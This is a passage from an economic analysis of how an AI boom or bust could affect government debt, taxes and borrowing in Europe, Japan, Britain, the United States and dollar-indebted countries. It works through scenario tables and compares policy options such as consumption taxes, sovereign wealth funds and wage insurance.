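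Italy has high debt, slow AI adoption and one of the lowest birth rates in Europe. But it ran a small primary surplus in 2025, while France ran a primary deficit of roughly 3 percent of GDP. France would have to close that deficit as well as pay the additional interest, so it could be in more danger than Italy despite having less debt relative to GDP. Former IMF chief economist Kenneth Rogoff (2026) doubts that Europe could absorb another major shock without a debt or financial crisis.

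Japan has by far the largest debt and, like Italy, one of the smallest expected gains from AI. But its gross debt overstates the risk, because its government owns large financial assets that would earn more if returns rose around the world.

Britain should gain more from AI than the other three, but it already pays more to borrow. Its ten-year bond yields are the highest in the G7 group of large rich economies, and over five years they have risen 1.1 percentage points more than the average for advanced economies.

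In the Office for Budget Responsibility's baseline projection, Britain's net debt rises from 95 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to about 300 percent in 2075–76. If productivity grew 0.4 percentage points a year faster, debt would reach about 180 percent instead. These projections keep interest rates unchanged. By a rough calculation, a rate one point higher throughout would reverse about 80 points of the 120-point reduction from faster growth.

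Britain also saves less on pensions during a boom than the United States, where retirees' benefits fall behind wages. Under Britain's "triple lock," the state pension rises each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, so it keeps up with wages. In the faster-growth scenario, most of the improvement in debt comes from other public spending growing more slowly than GDP. If all noninterest spending kept pace with GDP, debt would be only slightly lower than in the baseline.

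### Who taxes the profits?

The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that the British government collects 46 percent of wages and 27 percent of profits in tax. In a scenario it considers, wages fall from 40 to 20 percent of GDP by 2075–76 and profits rise by the same amount, which lowers tax revenue by nearly 4 percent of GDP.

The loss would be larger if some of the profits went abroad. Suppose a British bank pays employees £100 in wages and then replaces them with AI.

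| What happens to the £100 | British tax |
|---|---|
| The bank pays it as wages | £46 |
| The bank keeps all of it as profit | £27 |
| The bank pays £60 to a foreign AI company and keeps £40 as profit | £11 |

Britain would recover some of the lost tax if the displaced employees found other work, but it could tax little of the £60. Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office or another fixed base there. Many American technology companies sell to Europeans through Irish subsidiaries, so some of the tax on profits from French and Italian customers goes to Ireland.

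Governments can tax sales instead. European countries charge value-added tax when consumers buy foreign digital services, though businesses can usually reclaim it. Britain, France and Italy have also introduced taxes of 2 or 3 percent on some of large technology companies' revenue. Even if such a tax covered AI services, a 3 percent rate would recover only £1.80 of the £60.

These payments could become large. Lane reports that euro area residents pay five times as much to owners of intellectual property located in the United States as they did a decade ago.

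### Countries that borrow in dollars

Poorer countries that owe money in dollars face an additional risk. Their interest rate depends on conditions in the United States, but they have to repay the debt with income from their own economies.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could hurt such countries. Investors might move their money to places with better infrastructure and more reliable energy. Robots and AI could also bring factory and office work back to rich countries. The IMF paper draws on a workshop and a scenario exercise with about 50 participants, so these are expert judgments rather than model estimates. The participants expected AI to raise growth in poorer countries too, but by less than in rich ones.

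The Philippines earns roughly 8 percent of its GDP from call centers and other outsourced office work. Its government owes a little over 60 percent of GDP, about a third of it in foreign currencies. Suppose AI eliminates half of the outsourcing income and GDP falls by 4 percent. As the country earns fewer dollars, its currency weakens until a dollar costs 25 percent more.

| Step | Debt ratio |
|---|---|
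| Before the shock | 60% |
| Foreign debt becomes 25% more expensive | 65% |
| GDP falls by 4% | 68% |

The government's debt would rise by 8 percentage points of GDP without any new borrowing. A one-percentage-point rise in its interest rate would then add another 0.7 percent of GDP to its annual interest costs.

The loss could be smaller, since a weaker currency would help other exporters, and outsourcing companies could use AI to take on more complex work. AI has displaced few workers worldwide so far, but *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports early signs of displacement in several places, including call centers.

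### How countries could gain without leading in AI

Countries don't need to build advanced AI to benefit from it. The price of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent, according to Barhoumi and colleagues, and American investors are paying for most of the data centers. Lane argues that technology investment in leading countries also raises productivity in the countries that use the technology. A European company can rent a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and if it adopts AI later, it can learn from other companies' mistakes.

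Adoption in Europe has also been fast by some measures. The share of euro area employees who use AI at work rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025. Personal computers and the internet took about a decade to spread that far. But only 7 percent of firms use AI significantly, which means that few have reorganized their work around it yet.

Europe would also benefit from cheaper imports if AI lowered the price of American goods and services. European wages would buy more, but the debt ratio would fall only if businesses used the cheaper imports to produce more. But Lane warns that American companies could push European ones out of high-technology industries.

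Aldasoro and colleagues find that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have benefited from the AI boom because the prices of the chips and other AI equipment they export have risen faster than the prices of their imports. Countries that import this equipment to build data centers have lost from the same price changes. The gains are concentrated in a few companies. Five companies earned 43 percent of South Korea's export income in early 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier.

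Households and pension funds can also share in the boom by owning foreign stocks. The ECB (2026) reports that euro area households, companies and financial institutions have all increased their holdings of US technology shares. If a country's residents owned foreign AI stocks worth 20 percent of GDP and the price rose by half, they would gain 10 percent of GDP. A government that eventually taxed this gain at 15 percent would collect a one-time 1.5 percent of GDP, which would pay for little more than a year of Italy's extra interest.

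Governments benefit more when they own the stocks themselves. Japan's public pension fund is worth roughly 40 percent of GDP and keeps about a quarter of its money in foreign stocks. If those stocks rose by half, the fund would gain 5 percent of GDP. That gain would cover about two years of the extra interest Japan would eventually pay if rates rose by one percentage point, though the government would still need most of the money for pensions.

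## How should governments plan when the boom is uncertain?

Uncertainty about an AI boom favors starting to cut deficits early, although a sudden large cut could cause a recession. If the boom arrives, a government that has already cut its deficit can lower taxes or spend more, while one that waits for a boom that never comes has to make the same cuts later, with more debt and higher interest costs.

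### The cost of waiting ten years

Suppose two governments each owe 101 percent of GDP and run a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, like the United States today. The interest rate equals the growth rate. One government eliminates its primary deficit now, and the other waits ten years to see how AI affects growth. The table shows their debt ratios after ten years. The boom raises annual productivity growth by one percentage point from the start, and its effect on debt is estimated by doubling what Elmendorf and colleagues calculated for a half-point increase.

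| Policy | No boom | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the primary deficit now | 101% | about 77% |
| Wait | 127% | about 103% |

If the boom comes, the first government's taxpayers will have paid earlier than they needed to. But the government could then run a primary deficit of 2.4 percent of GDP for another ten years before its debt returned to 101 percent.

If the second government gets no boom, its debt ratio will be 26 points higher. By Swagel's estimate of how debt affects interest rates, its interest rate would be about 0.4 points higher. It would need to improve its primary balance by 3.1 percent of GDP to hold the debt ratio at 127 percent, compared with 2.6 percent if it had acted at once. Bringing the ratio back to 101 percent over the next 20 years would take an improvement of about 4 percent of GDP.

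Bobby Kogan and Jared Bernstein argue against waiting in the Center for American Progress' *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To*. They estimate that stabilizing US debt would take tax increases or spending cuts worth 2.6 percent of GDP, or about $840 billion in 2026. If investors forced Congress to act quickly, it would have to raise taxes by 15 percent or cut programs by 13 percent. If it spared defense, veterans and the main benefit programs, it would have to cut everything else by 57 percent. Apart from recoveries after recessions, the United States has improved its fiscal position by that much only once, and doing so took from 1992 to 2000.

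Rising debt also slows income growth even if no crisis comes, because government borrowing leaves less money for private investment. Kogan and Bernstein cite a 2025 CBO projection that income per person will grow by 47 percent by 2055, or by 52 percent if the debt ratio stops rising.

One argument for waiting is that if AI makes future taxpayers much richer, it may be fair to leave more of the bill to them. But Dynan and colleagues point out that AI could also raise the return on investment, which would be a reason to save more now. They conclude that economic theory doesn't settle whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits.

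Kogan and Bernstein describe a gradual approach proposed by Alan Auerbach and Danny Yagan. Congress would reduce deficits by 0.3 percent of GDP at first and by 1.7 percent in 2036. The goal is a 95 percent chance of keeping debt below 250 percent of GDP for a century. That ceiling is very high, but the goal resembles Blanchard's definition of sustainability, and the plan would cost little if a boom arrived in the next few years.

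Britain has already built faster productivity growth into its plans. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects productivity growth to rise to 1 percent a year, about twice its average over the past 15 years, and government borrowing to fall to £59 billion in 2030–31. If productivity growth stayed at 0.5 percent, borrowing would be £40 billion higher. If AI helped raise it to 1.5 percent, borrowing would be £50 billion lower.

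### What an AI bust would do to the budget

AI could also hurt public finances if investors decide they have paid too much for it. In *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) estimates that a bust would reduce US demand by 3 to 4 percent of GDP. AI investment, which he puts at 1.6 percent of GDP, would nearly stop. A 20 to 30 percent fall in stock prices would cost shareholders $16 to $24 trillion, and people typically spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. Unemployment would probably rise by 2 to 3 percentage points.

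The damage to the United States could be smaller, because American companies import much of their AI equipment. It could also be larger, since Baker (2026) calculates in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that stocks would lose about $40 trillion if they returned to their average price relative to earnings. China's index of AI and technology stocks has already fallen by 40 percent. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), reports that economists disagree about the size of the damage, but that many think a large drop in AI investment could cripple growth even without a crash.

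The table gives a rough estimate of how much a bust would add to the US debt ratio in two years. The estimate assumes GDP is 3.5 percent below its previous path and unemployment is 2.5 percentage points higher.

| Cause | Change in the debt ratio |
|---|---|
| GDP is smaller | +3.7 points |
| Tax revenue falls in line with GDP | +1.2 points |
| Taxes on profits and stock gains fall further, by 0.8% of GDP a year | +1.6 points |
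| More people claim jobless benefits | +0.1 points |
| Congress spends 2% of GDP a year on stimulus | +4.0 points |
| Interest rates fall by 2 points | −1.0 points |
| Total | about +10 points |

Ten percentage points of GDP is about as much debt as four years of primary deficits at today's level would add. It would offset most of the debt that a half-point increase in productivity growth would prevent over a decade.

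The figure for profits and stock gains comes from a British scenario in which stock prices fall 35 percent around the world. The OBR estimates that this would lower British GDP by at most 0.6 percent but add £26 billion to government borrowing in 2027–28, or about 0.8 percent of GDP, largely because several taxes depend on stock prices. The United States is exposed in the same way. According to Fortune (2026), capital gains taxes contributed more than any other source to the rise in federal revenue in the 1990s, and much of that revenue disappeared when stocks fell.

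Corporate tax revenue is harder to predict. US companies' pre-tax earnings rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026). If companies lost that increase, the government would lose at most about $250 billion a year at the 21 percent tax rate. The loss would probably be smaller, because companies that stop buying chips also stop deducting the cost of them.

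Jobless benefits cost little in this estimate because the average unemployed worker receives only $5,500 a year. Congress would probably extend them in a deep recession, as part of the stimulus. The Federal Reserve usually cuts rates in a recession, and about a third of federal debt falls due within a year, so the government would soon save on interest. But if inflation stayed high, the Fed might not cut rates by 2 points, and the saving would be smaller than the table shows.

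### Is debt no worry either way?

Baker argues that no one should worry about the debt, whether AI is a bubble or the start of a transformation. If it is a bubble, Baker expects people to care more about unemployment than about deficits, and low interest rates to make the debt easier to carry. That is a good reason not to cut deficits during a recession, but a weaker reason to ignore debt beforehand, because a government that enters a recession with less debt can borrow more freely to fight it.

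If AI is not a bubble, Baker expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year. GDP in 2036 would then be $42.8 trillion in today's dollars, instead of the $38.8 trillion CBO projects. Running annual deficits of $2 trillion rather than $1 trillion over the decade would add $10 trillion to the debt and $350 billion to $400 billion to annual interest costs. Baker thinks a country with $4 trillion more income could easily afford that.

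The country could, but the government would receive only part of the income. The table shows how much extra revenue it might collect in 2036.

| Case | Additional GDP | Tax rate on it | Additional revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's boom, average federal tax rate | $4.0 trillion | 17.3% | $690 billion |
| Baker's boom, all gains go to capital | $4.0 trillion | 15% | $600 billion |
| Baker's boom, companies write off most investment | $4.0 trillion | 6% | $240 billion |
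| AI adds 0.3 points a year to growth | $1.2 trillion | 17.3% | $200 billion |
| AI adds 0.15 points a year to growth | $0.6 trillion | 17.3% | $100 billion |

In the first two cases, but not the other three, the new revenue would pay the added interest, provided that Congress didn't spend it on something else.

The last two rows describe a modest gain from AI, a case Baker leaves out. He says AI companies' stock prices make sense only if the whole economy grows much faster. But profits can also rise because workers receive a smaller share of income. US corporate earnings grew by 30 percent in a year when the economy grew by about 2 percent. AI stocks could therefore stay expensive for years without a crash or a boom.

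A modest gain from AI would be worse for the debt than Baker's argument suggests, because the government would get neither the low interest rates of a recession nor the revenue of a boom. The larger GDP and smaller debt in Third Way's analysis of the Penn Wharton forecast would lower the debt ratio by about 3 percentage points by 2035. Primary deficits at today's level would cancel that reduction in little more than a year.

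Kogan and Bernstein add that even a large gain might happen only once. If AI helps a factory raise its output from 10 items an hour to 15, productivity grows by 50 percent and then stops growing unless AI keeps improving the work. A one-time 10 percent rise in GDP would lower US debt from 101 to about 92 percent of GDP. If spending and revenue kept their shares of GDP, debt would return to 101 percent in under four years.

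They advise governments to "hope for the best and plan for the worst," but warn that cutting aid to poor people or useful public investment would be worse than doing nothing. They disagree with Baker more about how urgent action is than about what to do. Baker also favors smaller deficits, and would begin by collecting taxes that people already owe. That would help in any scenario, and AI could make it easier. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove 2026) reports an estimate from the credit rating agency Moody's that countries with weak tax enforcement could use AI to collect additional taxes worth up to 1.3 percent of GDP.

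### Taxes for an economy with less work

Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax if AI can do essentially all valuable work. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, wages shrink as a share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes.

In the first stage, they recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes. A 25 percent tax on spending has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. In both cases, someone with $100 can buy goods priced at $80 before tax. Owners of capital therefore pay a consumption tax even if they have no wages, and it doesn't penalize them for saving.

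A consumption tax would also raise money if AI disappointed. US consumer spending is roughly two-thirds of GDP, so a 5 percent tax on four-fifths of it would raise about 2.7 percent of GDP, enough to eliminate today's primary deficit. The main drawback is that poorer households spend more of their income, and compensating them would use up some of the revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood also favor taxing income from things nobody can make more of, such as land, radio frequencies, satellite orbits and some unique datasets. A tax on data centers may discourage companies from building them, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. The same applies to monopoly profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. These profits are hard to identify, because a high profit may be the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

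In the second stage, consumption taxes would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI's capital to harvesting a growing forest. Suppose AI systems own capital worth $100 trillion, which grows by 20 percent a year before tax. At the end of the first year, a 4 percent tax raises $4.8 trillion and a 10 percent tax raises $12 trillion. But the lower tax leaves more capital to grow, and after about 15 years it raises more each year than the higher tax.

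In the simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. This result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. In a similar example where people care more about spreading consumption evenly over time, the best rate is about 11 percent.

The two stages also determine when proposed AI taxes make sense.

| Tax | When it fits | Cost of adopting it too early |
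|---|---|---|
| Tokens (units of AI output) or robot services sold to consumers | First stage | Small, if businesses are exempt |
| Ownership of computing hardware | Mainly second stage | Less investment in AI |
| Ownership of robots | Mainly second stage | Less investment in automation |

A tax on the AI that a bakery uses for its accounts would raise the cost of bread and discourage the bakery from becoming more efficient. A government that relied on such taxes now could weaken the growth it hopes for. Korinek and Lockwood allow one exception while human work is still valuable, because a robot tax could then encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers rather than replaces them.

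Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers the move to consumption taxes less radical, since most rich countries already have them. He worries more about people who lose their work, and doubts that a universal basic income would be enough. He suggests using tax revenue to subsidize work that people find meaningful but the market doesn't reward. He is also puzzled by the second stage, because it is unclear why AI systems that had escaped human control would pay taxes at all.

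### Taxing capital or owning it

Raising taxes on capital helps most if AI moves income from workers to owners. Dynan and colleagues describe a proposal by the law professor Zachary Liscow to raise the top income tax and corporate tax rates to earlier levels and stop exempting capital gains at death. Without that shift in income, these changes would still raise revenue, but less. They would also discourage some investment and might push companies abroad. Weinzierl thinks the benefits could outweigh these drawbacks, because people are more likely to accept an economic system as legitimate if its biggest winners pay tax.

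A government could instead buy stocks through a public investment fund, known as a sovereign wealth fund. Korinek and Lockwood call this a form of insurance because the fund would gain value if AI raised profits while revenue from wage taxes fell. Dynan and colleagues add that companies try to reduce their taxes but want to reward their shareholders, who would include the government. A later Congress might also find it harder to give up public shares than to cut a tax rate.

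Suppose a government borrows 10 percent of GDP to buy stocks, and the interest rate equals the growth rate.

| Value of the stocks after ten years, relative to GDP | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Doubles | +10% of GDP |
| Rises at the 2024 return on private assets | +3% of GDP |
| Halves | −5% of GDP |

The fund would protect the budget against a fall in wages but make an AI bust more damaging to it, since the fund would lose money just as tax revenue fell. A fund that owned companies in many industries and countries would be less risky than one that bought only AI stocks. South Korea's economy already depends heavily on chip exports, but Bove reports that the country plans to invest 5.7 percent of GDP through a new fund over five years, almost entirely in high-tech industries.

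Growiec and colleagues prefer to give everyone a share of capital, or to pay everyone an income funded by taxes on capital. They argue that if AI did all essential work, income would flow mainly to the owners of computers and robots, so other policies would do little to reduce inequality. Giving away shares would help households directly, but the government would benefit only through taxes on the returns from those shares.

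### Which bonds should governments sell?

Long-term bonds protect a government against rising interest rates and let it keep more of the gain from a surprise boom. But they usually cost more than short-term bonds, and if rates fall after an AI bust, the government has to keep paying the old rate, which could be expensive with US ten-year yields above 5 percent.

GDP-linked bonds pay investors more when the economy grows quickly and less when it grows slowly. They protect the government if the boom never comes, but the government gives up much of the gain if it does.

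The table compares three kinds of debt over ten years. The government starts with debt of 100 percent of GDP and a primary balance of zero. One-year bonds pay 2 percent, or 4 percent in a boom. Ten-year bonds pay a fixed 2.3 percent, and GDP-linked bonds pay half a point more than the growth rate. All rates are real, and the extra costs of ten-year and GDP-linked bonds are assumptions.

| Type of debt | Growth of 1% | Growth of 2% | Growth of 4% |
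|---|---|---|---|
| One-year bonds | 110% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-year bonds | 114% | 103% | 85% |
| GDP-linked bonds | 105% | 105% | 105% |

GDP-linked bonds would be most useful to countries such as Italy, which could face higher interest rates without much extra growth. However, governments have rarely issued them on a large scale, and investors might demand a higher premium than the one used in the table. GDP can also be a poor guide to what a government can afford. If Ireland had had such bonds outstanding in 2015, its payments would have jumped because multinational companies raised its GDP by moving their patents there.

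### Help that starts when workers need it

A program that starts spending only if job losses happen is among the cheapest ways to prepare for them. Dynan and colleagues suggest reviving a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. The original program stopped accepting newly displaced workers in 2022.

The program offered training and, for workers aged 50 and over, wage insurance. Someone who moved from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could receive half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for up to two years. Because payments began only when a person took a new job, they encouraged people to return to work. Dynan and colleagues cite research that found eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run.

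In one scenario, AI displaces 3 million workers at a time. Paying each of them $5,000 a year would cost about 0.05 percent of GDP. If AI displaced few people, the program would cost much less and could still help people who lost jobs for other reasons.

Dynan and colleagues think it may be useful now to start a modernized version of this program on a limited scale and to have the government buy a modest amount of stock. Congress could expand both if AI proved more disruptive. They warn that waiting for clear evidence is also risky, because much of the debate about Chinese imports in the 2000s came after the damage had become entrenched. If AI greatly enriched the owners of capital, they might also become powerful enough to block later changes.

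They also suggest writing automatic triggers into law. Help for workers could begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and stock purchases could begin if capital's share of income passed a threshold. The unemployment trigger would also be useful in an AI bust, because the payments would support spending. The capital-share trigger is harder to design because the US labor share is already at a record low, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. A badly chosen threshold could commit the government to buying stocks near the top of a bubble.
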